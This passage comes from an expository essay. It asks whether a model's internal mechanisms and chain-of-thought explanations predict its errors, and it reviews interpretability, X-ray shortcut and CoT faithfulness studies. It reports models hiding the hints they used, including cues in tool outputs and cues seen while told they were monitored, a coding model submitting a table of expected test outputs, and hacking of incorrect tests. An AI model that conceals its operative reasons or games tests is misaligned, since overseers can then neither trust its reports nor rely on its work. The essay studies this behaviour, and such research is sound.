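1. Run the model on the new input and note its answer. Here it is Tom, the second name.
2. Copy the part of the internal state that carries the position.
3. Run the model on a sentence it is known to handle correctly, such as one about Lena and Paul where the answer is Lena. Replace the matching part of its state with the copy.
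4. See whether the answer changes to Paul, the second name. Repeat this with other known sentences and use the share of expected answers as the score.

A high score means that the copied part reliably carries "second", so the model probably reached Tom in its usual way. A low score suggests that it didn't, and the method predicts that the answer is wrong. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new question.

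*Value probing* takes less computation because it avoids the repeated runs, but it was usually less accurate. The researchers train a simple classifier on known examples to read "first" or "second" from the same part of the internal state. The score for a new input is the classifier's confidence in the more likely value, so an input whose internal state lies near the boundary between the two values gets a low score.

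Huang and colleagues compared these methods with earlier ones, which use either the model's confidence in its answer or classifiers that predict errors from parts of the internal state chosen without regard to what they do. On changed inputs, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC (here, the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one) by 13.84% over the earlier methods, and it did best under eight of the ten changes.

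The earlier methods often worked well until the inputs changed. On ordinary PriceTag questions, a classifier that predicted errors from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt scored 0.955. Replacing only the currency symbol lowered its score to 0.627, so the classifier may have learned a shortcut of its own. Counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. In the city task, the researchers made the examples in the prompt increasingly misleading. The model's accuracy was 89% when the example cities were all in Vietnam and 72% when they were all in Suriname. The score for predicting errors from the model's confidence fell from 0.903 to 0.693, while counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

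The advantage depended on how much the researchers knew about the mechanism. On ordinary MMLU questions, the new methods did no better than the model's confidence. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, but the only mechanism Huang and colleagues could use was how the model picks an option from a list, and checking that step can't show whether the model got the algebra right.

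These results bear mainly on the converse claim, that a right reason predicts success. All the known mechanisms were sound ways of doing their tasks, so the experiments did not test what a model with a wrong reason would do. They suggest that a sound mechanism helps predict success on new inputs if an evaluator can check that the model is still using it on those inputs. Because this check requires the new input itself, it is better suited to flagging likely failures during use than to predicting them before release.

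Such an alarm would also be less useful in practice than in these tests, where half of the answers were wrong. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 89% of the flagged answers are wrong. If 4% of all answers are wrong, only 25% of the flagged answers are wrong, and people may start to ignore the alarm.

### Image markers and X-rays

Medical images offer a more realistic test, because nobody designed the shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) studied networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. It used *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Some maps highlighted the edges of the image and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body.

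*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes in detail a study of networks that diagnosed disease from medical images. Explanation maps highlighted markers in the images. To check the maps, the researchers swapped the markers between positive and negative images. This changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the markers were an operative reason for the diagnoses. The markers had predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, where this was no longer true, the networks lost about half their performance.

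This fits the argument about wrong reasons well, but the team did not predict the drop in performance. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they first saw it on new datasets and then looked for the shortcuts. The study also shows that an explanation can be accurate without indicating a problem. Oh and Jin point out that the maps highlighted a marker just as they would a cloudy patch on the lung. To recognise the marker as a wrong reason, someone had to know what radiologists look for and where the images came from.

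If relying on the wrong parts of an image causes failure, making a network rely on the right parts should help. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* by marking the relevant region of each training image and discouraging networks from using the rest. They began with artificial pictures containing one or two crosses, with a box in one corner that indicated the right answer during training but the wrong answer in the test. An ordinary network relied on the box and gave the opposite of the correct answers in the test. The methods that moved the saliency maps onto the crosses also improved performance.

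They did not go together on real X-rays. In one experiment, networks had to detect enlarged hearts. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one source of X-rays, and in the test 90% came from the other. In another experiment, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the researchers reversed which of two camera views went with the disease. They measured how well a map matched the marked region by *overlap*, the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

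| Training method | Heart: AUC-ROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC-ROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffle pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalise internal changes when those pixels are shuffled | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalise sensitivity to those pixels | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The ordinary pneumonia network scored 0.20, far worse than guessing, as premise 2 predicts for a network that follows the camera view. The method that raised this score most, to 0.68, slightly lowered the overlap. The method with the best overlap did only as well as guessing. For hearts, shuffling the pixels gave the best average score but did not improve the overlap.

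A network's reasons may still matter, because a saliency map shows where in the image the output depends on something, but not what it depends on there. If one hospital's machine produces darker images, the lungs will be darker too, and a network that uses this difference can have a map centred on the lungs. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't remove misleading features inside the marked region. They also used fairly small datasets and large, deliberate reversals. Their results are good evidence against using a saliency map to certify that a model will generalize, but weaker evidence about what would happen if someone really replaced the wrong reason with the right one.

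### A proxy that no available test can separate

The classifier's reliance on markers became apparent at new hospitals, but Oh and Jin describe a wrong reason that might never become apparent. Suppose that sick patients lie or stand slightly differently for their X-rays at every hospital whose images researchers can obtain. One classifier uses signs of disease and another uses the patient's position. The two give the same answer for every available patient, so their test records are identical.

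In this example, the two features agree at every hospital we can get images from, so collecting more data leaves the two classifiers' records identical. If the features disagreed at a new hospital, the second classifier would fail there, exposing the problem as it did with the markers.

A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show whether the model relies on position or disease. Since no such patient turns up, researchers could edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the position, or look for a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either way, they must already suspect that the model uses position and know enough medicine to separate it from disease.

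Oh and Jin use the example to argue that scientists can't learn how a disease works just by explaining an accurate model, but the example also matters for forecasting. Relying on position causes no errors as long as position and disease go together for every patient the classifier sees. The classifier could fail if a hospital changes its procedures and position no longer tracks disease. An evaluator could forecast that failure after finding the dependence on position by editing images, but not from the test records alone.

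### Must a predictor be a cause?

Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetic studies that link red hair to people's response to painkillers. A doctor can use this link without supposing that hair colour affects how the drug works. Similarly, Li and colleagues think a description of a network's internals is good enough if it predicts what the network will do.

Huang and colleagues found that the causes of a model's answer were more dependable predictors of its errors. Many parts of the Llama model's internal state predicted errors on ordinary inputs, but few still did after the inputs changed, and most of those were parts the model used to produce its answer. However, some parts in the early layers strongly affected the answer but hardly predicted whether it would be right, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

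The two findings are compatible because the experiments compare different things. Li and colleagues compared many networks, and a side effect of learning a rule can show which networks have learned it. Huang and colleagues compared many inputs to the same model, where a side effect is less useful because rewording an input can change the side effect without changing the answer. Side effects also depend on how a network was trained, which may be why hierarchical heads became less predictive for networks with unfamiliar settings.

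Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, separate prediction from causes even further. They compare their method to measuring cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease before they understood why. Inside an image classifier, the pictures of each class form a cloud of points. They measured properties of these clouds, including how many useful directions the clouds spread in. When the clouds were more compressed, the network's features tended to be less useful for recognising new kinds of object.

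They then examined 20 publicly available network designs, each with an older version and a newer one that had higher ordinary accuracy. Where the older version's clouds were less compressed, it tended to do better on new kinds of object. Someone could use this comparison to choose between the versions without knowing the operative reason of either. But the comparison gives only a general warning, not the specific forecast that a known wrong reason allows.

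### From small networks to frontier models

Li and colleagues' parentheses networks had at most about 153,000 parameters, and their question-forming networks had about 19 million. The researchers also knew in advance which rules the networks might learn and could train hundreds of networks to see which patterns went with which rule. They warn that individual attention heads matter less in larger models and that meaningful patterns are harder to find when nobody knows the candidate rules. A company with one very expensive model can't train hundreds of copies to find out which patterns are reliable signs of a rule.

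Huang and colleagues worked with a much larger model, but on narrow tasks with short answers. They also tried counterfactual simulation on a 13-billion-parameter model, where it scored 0.877 on ordinary inputs from the city task. They did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because that would have taken too much computing power. Long programs and scientific arguments pose a harder problem, because nobody has a complete description of the right mechanism to check for.

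Some evidence suggests that descriptions of a large model's internals can remain valid on unfamiliar inputs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) identified patterns of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, that corresponded to recognisable concepts. The researchers found the patterns using only text, but the patterns also responded to images. They hope interpretability could one day serve as a "test set for safety", though they call these observations very preliminary. Even if a pattern responds to the same concept in a new setting, it may affect behaviour differently there. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), detecting generalization failures is still a significant challenge for interpretability.

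The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a competition announced in July 2026, tests this on harder problems. Entrants examine a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem and predict whether it will also solve variants, such as the same triangle question with different side lengths. The organisers report that such variants can systematically mislead models including GPT 5.2. They tried two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter model that placed in the top three of an earlier mathematics competition. A classifier that read the model's internal state was right 58% of the time, plus or minus 7.5 points, so it may have been no better than guessing. A method based on how confident the model was while reasoning reached 69%, plus or minus about 10 points. Neither method identifies why the model got the original answer right, so a developer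 couldn't use either to work out which change to the triangle is likely to cause a mistake.

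## Stated reasons: unfaithful and unsound chains of thought

To look inside a model, researchers need access to its weights and usually some idea of how it does the task. Anyone can read a chain of thought, so people often use it to find out why a model answered as it did. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *CoT Is Not Explainability* that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model.

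A chain of thought can be bad in two ways. It is *unfaithful* if the stated reason doesn't match the operative reason, so that something else produced the answer. It is *unsound* if the reasoning contains a mistake, even if the answer is right. For example, suppose a model has to simplify 16/64. Dividing the top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4. Crossing out the two sixes also gives 1/4, but only by luck. If a note in the prompt says that a professor thinks the answer is 1/4, the model could get there in four ways:

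| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Divides by 16 and says so | Crosses out the sixes and says so |
| Unfaithful | Copies the note, then writes that it divided by 16 | Copies the note, then writes that it crossed out the sixes |

Models produce all four combinations of faithful or unfaithful and sound or unsound reasoning, though few experiments check both properties at once. Models often work through a problem correctly step by step, which is faithful and sound, and they often carry a written mistake into the answer, which is faithful but unsound. When a false hint changes a model's answer and the model argues for that answer without mentioning the hint, the argument is unfaithful and must also contain a mistake. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes reasoning that is sound but unfaithful. A coding model may write a sound analysis of a bug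 but then, instead of using it, submit a table of the outputs that the visible tests expect.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

Most of the evidence of unfaithfulness comes from experiments with hints, which usually follow these steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.
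4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The first three steps identify an operative reason the same way that swapping the genders of the two nursing candidates did. The last step compares that reason with the stated one.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to the essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature affected the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it.

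In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They gave the models six kinds of hint, and the rate at which models disclosed the hints they used was often below 20%. Anthropic reported that the unfaithful chains of thought were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hints just to be brief. Further training on correct answers raised disclosure a little, but the improvement soon levelled off.

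In these experiments the hint was part of the user's message. But a model working as an agent also reads emails, notes and search results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the location of a cue matters. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model can learn the user's politics from a short summary or infer them from raw material such as emails. Either kind of cue could appear in the user's message or in a tool's output. The researchers counted a chain of thought as disclosing the cue only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference.

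All 15 open-weight models disclosed less when the cue came from a tool, even though its wording was identical. They also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference. The difference between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. If c is the share of answers that follow the cue and d is the share of those that disclose it, then

undisclosed following = c × (1 − d).

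Across the models, c was between 43% and 58% in every condition. If c is 50% and d falls from 80% to 20%, undisclosed following rises from 10% to 40% of all answers.

Some of these answers may not have depended on the cue. Every scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always took the same side would appear to follow them half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only scenarios where the model took no firm position without a cue, but did not eliminate it.

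Simple instructions didn't reliably close the gap between user messages and tools. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15 models, but for some of these it narrowed because the models more often followed a cue in the user's message without disclosing it.

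### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A language model produces each token, a word or part of a word, in one forward pass, which is a single run of its input through all its layers. Recognising that a professor favours option A is simple enough for the model to do in one pass. A longer calculation may have intermediate results that the model can use only if it writes them down. In a reply to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that the hints in these experiments were too simple for us to learn much about dangerous plans, which would need many steps of reasoning.

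METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems they had failed in ten out of ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The 131 clues ranged from obvious to puzzling. One was an email exchange about a donkey eating pasta that required the reader to solve a brainteaser and add 4. METR estimated how well each model could decode each clue without a chain of thought, then looked at the clues that a model could solve reliably with one but almost never without.

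In 21,272 attempts with such clues, METR found only three in which a model may have both failed to show its steps and failed to mention the clue. This standard of faithfulness was relaxed. If the clue was "7 + 8 × 2" and the model wrote that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then added 7, METR counted this as faithful because the model showed the steps, even though it lied about where they came from. When METR counted responses as faithful only if they acknowledged the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

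METR also asked another model to judge from the chain of thought whether the answer came from a clue, without showing it the clue. This detector caught 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the clues were simple enough to use without written reasoning. A model that copies the answer to a hard problem usually doesn't write the pages of working that solving it would produce.

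*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a related objection to the hint experiments, arguing that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a neat narrative shouldn't be expected to include everything a network computes. That seems right as a general standard for explanations. But if the omitted hint determined the answer, someone who reads only the explanation won't know that a different hint would change it.

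METR's results don't extend easily to every kind of task. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and its problems had answers that are hard to reach without visible work. Advice about refugees is different, because a model can argue fluently for either side after only briefly noting the user's politics. When Gema and colleagues asked a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to identify answers that followed the user's preference, reading the chain of thought gave it a detectable advantage only if the cue was in the user's message.

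Anthropic's finding that models were less faithful on harder questions is probably compatible with METR's finding that they were more faithful with harder clues. A harder question gives a model more reason to use the hint but doesn't make the hint harder to understand. To use a harder clue, the model has to do some work, and much of that work appears in its chain of thought.

### Detecting an answer that came first

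A model that takes its answer from a simple hint can settle on it before writing any reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tried to detect this by cutting off the chain of thought after each step and measuring how far the model had already committed to an answer. They plotted commitment against progress through the chain and calculated the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 if commitment rises steadily from 0 to 1, and 0.9 if commitment stays at 0.9 throughout.

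They measured commitment by the *entropy* of the model's probabilities at the point where it would give its answer. Entropy is high if the probability is spread over many possible outputs and low if nearly all of it is on one. The evaluator needs access to these probabilities but doesn't have to know the correct answer or suspect a particular hint.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on chains of thought whose answers were right with a hint and wrong without it. For a three-billion-parameter model, the probability that such a chain showed earlier commitment than an honest one was 0.78 on mathematics problems with a professor's hint. The probability was 0.87 when the model had learned that each question's number was also its answer, and above 0.9 for a version trained with a faulty grader that also accepted any multiple of 5. On questions about code, the probabilities were between 0.64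 and 0.77.

Early commitment to an answer doesn't prove that a model has a wrong reason, because a model that remembers a fact or sees the solution quickly will also commit early. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026), a survey, reports evidence that when models stop to check their work, they mostly confirm the answer they already have and rarely change it. Much of an ordinary chain of thought may therefore follow a decision that the model made for good reasons. An evaluator who finds early commitment should try to find out what it was based on, for example by removing parts of the prompt.

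### Training models to reason through the text

Jia and colleagues divide faithfulness into three properties of a chain of thought C, which comes between the prompt P and the answer A. The chain is *sufficient* if a reader can predict the answer from it, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low. It is *complete* if the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer once the chain is known, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. It is *necessary* if changing the chain would change the answer. If a hint in the prompt changes the answer while the chain stays the same, the chain isn't complete. If an evaluator inserts a mistake into the chain and the answer stays the same, that part of the chain probably wasn't necessary.

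The study compared two models on questions where a hint changed the answer. One model acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and the other 54.3%. Some of the study's measures ranked the models correctly without using this information, but one measure of necessity ranked them in the wrong order.

They then tried to make small models more faithful during reinforcement learning. In one method, they stopped the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the training algorithm adjusted the weights, so the algorithm could improve the answer only through the chain of thought. This and similar methods made shortcuts more visible in the text, and in some settings the models also became less likely to follow wrong hints.

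Revealing a shortcut in the chain of thought doesn't remove it. If a coding model writes "I will return the expected outputs from a table" and then does so, its chain of thought is faithful, but its program will still fail on any input that isn't in the table. A developer who reads the chain of thought will know this in advance.

### Right answers with invalid steps

To measure soundness, evaluators have to check the steps as well as the answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* with 1,200 puzzles about the order of events. For example, a model might be told that A comes after C and that B happens during C, and then asked whether A comes after B. The models had to list their steps in a fixed format so that a program could check each one against everything that follows from the given facts.

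The table shows shares of all questions, averaged over six levels of difficulty. The last column is the second divided by the sum of the first two.

| Model | Right answer, valid steps | Right answer, invalid step | Share of right answers with an invalid step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 41.1% | 28.0% | 41% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 45.4% | 26.0% | 36% |
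| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.8% | 19.9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 13.9% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 12.2% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.5% | 7.8% | 9% |

The opposite mismatch also occurred. Two smaller models reached the wrong answer after entirely valid steps on about 8% or 9% of the questions.

Zhou and colleagues' evidence doesn't show that right answers with invalid steps are "spurious guessing", as they call them. The models first reasoned freely, then wrote the list of steps that the program checked. A model could reason correctly, make a mistake when it summarised its reasoning, and still give the right answer. The program also marks steps invalid when they are true but incomplete. For example, if the facts imply that A ended before B began, it rejects "A ended before B began or exactly as B began".

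Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that looked relevant. When the models had to explain their answers, the passage lowered the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1%, and the share with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. But the share of responses in which the answer followed from the stated reasoning hardly changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%, so a reader who checked only for that consistency would have missed almost all of the decline.

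Ordinary training does little to discourage unsound reasoning. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, points out that if the grader rewards only the final answer, a valid chain of thought and a fabricated one earn the same reward if they reach the same answer. Even a small additional reward can then change which kind the model writes.

### Judges that choose correctly for unsound reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on whether a model that is right for an unsound reason does worse later. It studies models that serve as judges, which read two responses to a prompt, write an explanation and pick the better response. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is kind and happens to include a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. The judge picks the kind response, but its explanation is that lists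 are easier to read.

Lai and colleagues call this *spurious correctness* and measure it as the share of a judge's correct picks whose explanation misses the main point of a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference explanations and compared the judges' explanations with them. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the judge RRM-32B and the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B picked the better response about equally often (74.7% and 74.1% of the time), but 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct picks were spurious, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

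The researchers then used each judge to grade another model, Qwen3-8B, during reinforcement learning. Both judges gave that model steadily higher rewards as training went on. Qwen3-8B's scores on separate tests also improved when the judge was Qwen3-14B, but they collapsed when it was RRM-32B.

These two judges differ in many ways besides their explanations, so the next experiment is more informative. Lai and colleagues trained new judges from the same starting models by two methods. One rewarded a judge for every correct pick, while the other, R-Align, rewarded a correct pick only if the explanation also matched the reference. They then used each judge to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, which averaged 53.9 on eight tests before this training.

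| Judge | Correct picks (HelpSteer3) | Of these, spurious | Trained model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for picks | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, unchanged | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for picks | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

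The three judges based on Qwen3-8B were almost equally accurate, but the model trained with the R-Align judge scored about two points higher than the one trained with the judge rewarded only for its picks. In an exception to this pattern, rewarding Qwen3-14B only for its picks increased its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%, yet the model trained with that judge did slightly better than the one trained with the unchanged judge.

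Lai and colleagues report that the share of picks that were correct and had a matching explanation correlated with the trained models' scores at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. The share that were correct, regardless of explanation, correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. But much of this gap is due to RRM-32B. For the six judges in the table, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 when a matching explanation is required and 0.65 to 0.81 when it isn't. Requiring a matching explanation still raises the correlation, but by less than in the headline figures, and six judges is a very small sample.

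It is also uncertain why R-Align works. Its judges learned from Gemini 3 Pro's explanations, which gave them information that the other judges never received, so they may simply have become better judges. Nobody checked that the judges' own explanations were faithful, so a judge that praised the bulleted list may have been responding to the kindness.

In the notation p × q, p is the share of separating cases, which here are pairs in which the response with the list is worse. These may be rare in a benchmark. But if the judge did respond to the list, reinforcement learning with that judge rewards the model for adding lists whether or not they help, so p should increase as training continues. This makes premise 3, that deployment contains separating cases, easier to defend for a grader than for most other models.

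### Predicting answers from explanations

Even an imperfect explanation may help someone predict a model's behavior, a property researchers call *counterfactual simulatability*. To measure it, they show a predictor (usually another language model) a question and the first model's answer, then ask how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. They repeat this with the first model's explanation included and check whether the predictions improve.

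Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models in this way on 7,000 changed questions. In a typical pair of questions, the model had to say whether a patient has heart disease, and the second patient differed from the first in one or two features, such as age. They report the *normalized simulatability gain*,

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

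The gain is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes, after subtracting any new errors it causes. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, errors fall from 30 to 21 per 100 predictions, which is a gain of 30%.

Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 36.5%. The average gain varied by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both people and language models as predictors and also found that explanations helped.

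Most of the benefit didn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by less for the others. The substitute explanations were therefore about 90% as useful as the models' own. The difference was consistent across families, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasons.

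Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car in one dilemma, citing a principle against taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found less encouraging results when it tested explanations on more open-ended investigations of model behaviour. The predictors included Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model. Explanations from the original models did not improve predictions. Training the models to explain themselves better helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims about their own behaviour that were often false.

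The measurements can also mislead. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that explanations changed predictors' answers only slightly, and suggest that the predictors may mostly have been solving the original task. In one test, half of the model's answers to be predicted were wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, predictors with no explanations or examples scored above 70%, presumably because they often made the same mistakes as the model. A small gain from adding an explanation may therefore mean either that the explanation was uninformative or that the predictor didn't use it.

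Researchers can tell the predictor to avoid this. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) warned their predictor that assuming the model answers correctly would not work. But when Poché and colleagues explicitly told their predictors to simulate the model, accuracy generally fell.

The normalized gain also depends on how predictable the model is without an explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to follow the rules it stated. The accuracy of predictors who never saw the rules rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for the rules to improve predictions. A model's normalized gain can therefore fall even as its behavior becomes more consistent with its explanations.

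### What a bad explanation predicts

Suppose the model that simplified 16/64 now has to simplify 13/39, with no note in the prompt. If it crossed out the sixes before, it will probably cross out the threes now and answer 1/9 instead of 1/3. In that case the unsound step lets us predict the exact error, as premise 4 requires, because it was also the operative reason. If the model instead copied the note and made up the step afterwards, we have no basis for this prediction, because the model may be able to divide by 13.

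Before relying on the forecast, an evaluator can remove the note to see whether the answer depended on it. If the model still answers 1/4, the evaluator can change the step in the chain of thought so that it leads to a different answer, and see whether the model gives that answer. Correcting the step alone would show little, because both methods give 1/4.

Knowing that an explanation is unfaithful helps us even less to predict answers to new questions, unless we also know what produced the original answer. In the hint experiments we do know, because the model's answer changed when the professor's note was added. Based on that change, a model that followed the note without mentioning it will probably follow a note that says 1/5. The misleading explanation shows only that the evaluator can't rely on the model to report such notes.

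The rate of either kind of failure can still be useful evidence about a model. A judge whose explanations often miss the point deserves more testing before anyone uses it to train another model, even if nobody knows which of its explanations are faithful. The evidence is weaker for an individual answer. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether the puzzles that models solved with an invalid step were the ones they got wrong after a small change to the facts.

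## What a model learns when it is rewarded for right action with wrong reasons

Some researchers think that if a model does the right thing for a wrong reason, continuing to reward it in the hope that the reason improves may make the problem worse, because training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action. If a coding model writes correct programs only because it predicts that someone will run them, rewarding those programs might make the model more concerned with being checked.

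The claim is that when training makes an output more likely, it also increases the influence of the reason that produced the output, even if the reward depends only on the output. This goes further than the usual account of shortcuts, in which a model can learn the wrong rule because the training data fit both that rule and the right one. If the claim is true, a model could learn a bad reason even from data that consistently favour the good one.

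### The written reasoning and the hidden computation

"The reason that produced the output" could mean the reasoning the model wrote or the computation inside it. For the written reasoning, the claim follows almost directly from how training works. Given a prompt P, a model writes a chain of thought C and then an answer A, with probability

P(C, A | P) = P(C | P) × P(A | P, C).

Training on the whole response raises both factors, so the model becomes more likely to write that kind of reasoning, whether or not the answer depended on it. This change is less certain to affect the model's later answers.

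A more ambitious version of the claim concerns hidden computation. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* holds that if grabbing rubbish earns a high reward, reinforcement learning will strengthen the circuits that lead a robot to grab it. The main objection is that training adjusts the weights in whatever direction most quickly makes the rewarded output more likely, which need not strengthen the circuits that produced it.

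A very small network shows how this can happen. Suppose two internal signals contribute to an answer's score, each multiplied by a weight. The first signal has strength 1 and weight 2, so it contributes 2. The second has strength 3 but weight 0, so it contributes nothing, and the first is the only operative reason. To raise the score, training increases each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal. It can also increase each signal in proportion to its weight, by changing earlier layers. With a step size of 0.5, the contributions are:

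| | Signal the model used | Signal it ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| After changing the weights only | 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 |
| After changing the signals too | 2 × 2.5 = 5 | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 |

If only the weights change, the signal that played no part becomes the main reason for the answer. If the earlier layers also change, the original reason remains slightly stronger. In both cases, training strengthens the reason the model used but can also strengthen another, and we can't tell from the arithmetic alone which will matter more in a large network.

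There is some evidence that easily noticed features affect how agents behave in unfamiliar environments. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training pipelines, and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They identified salient features as an important influence on the agents' behavior there.

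### Honest solutions that led to more hacking

In 2025, researchers tested whether a model could learn to hack from examples that contained no hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each had several test cases, one of them wrong. For example, one test for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers required it to return 20 when given 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test, so to pass, a program has to treat those three numbers as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

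The experiment had four steps:

1. Give the model the problems with an added prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, or it would not be rewarded. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. Sample ten responses to each problem, select honest ones and discard any hacks that remain.
3. Remove the added prompt from these examples, then fine-tune the model on the reasoning and solutions.
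4. Test the model on new problems of the same kind.

After this training, the model hacked significantly more often than before. When the researchers trained it on honest solutions but left the added prompt in the examples, it hacked less often.

The increase is surprising because every training problem was a separating case, in which passing the incorrect test required a different program from the one that solved the problem. The training data always contained the correct program. The test problems were also familiar in kind, since the researchers had split a single set of problems into training and test sets.

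The likely explanation is the reasoning in the training examples. The model mentioned the test cases in half of them, said it intended to pass the tests in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model had to write a function that finds the largest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected the first number even though that wasn't the largest, and reasoned that it should write a program to match, but then wrote an ordinary maximum function. Most of the reasoning was less suspicious. Of ten random examples, the researchers judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

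Without the added prompt, GPT-4o-mini presumably wouldn't have thought as much about passing the tests. Training taught it to think about them even without the prompt, and on new problems this could lead to a hack. The honest solutions should have made hacking less likely, but the model already wrote honest solutions most of the time, so it had less to learn from them.

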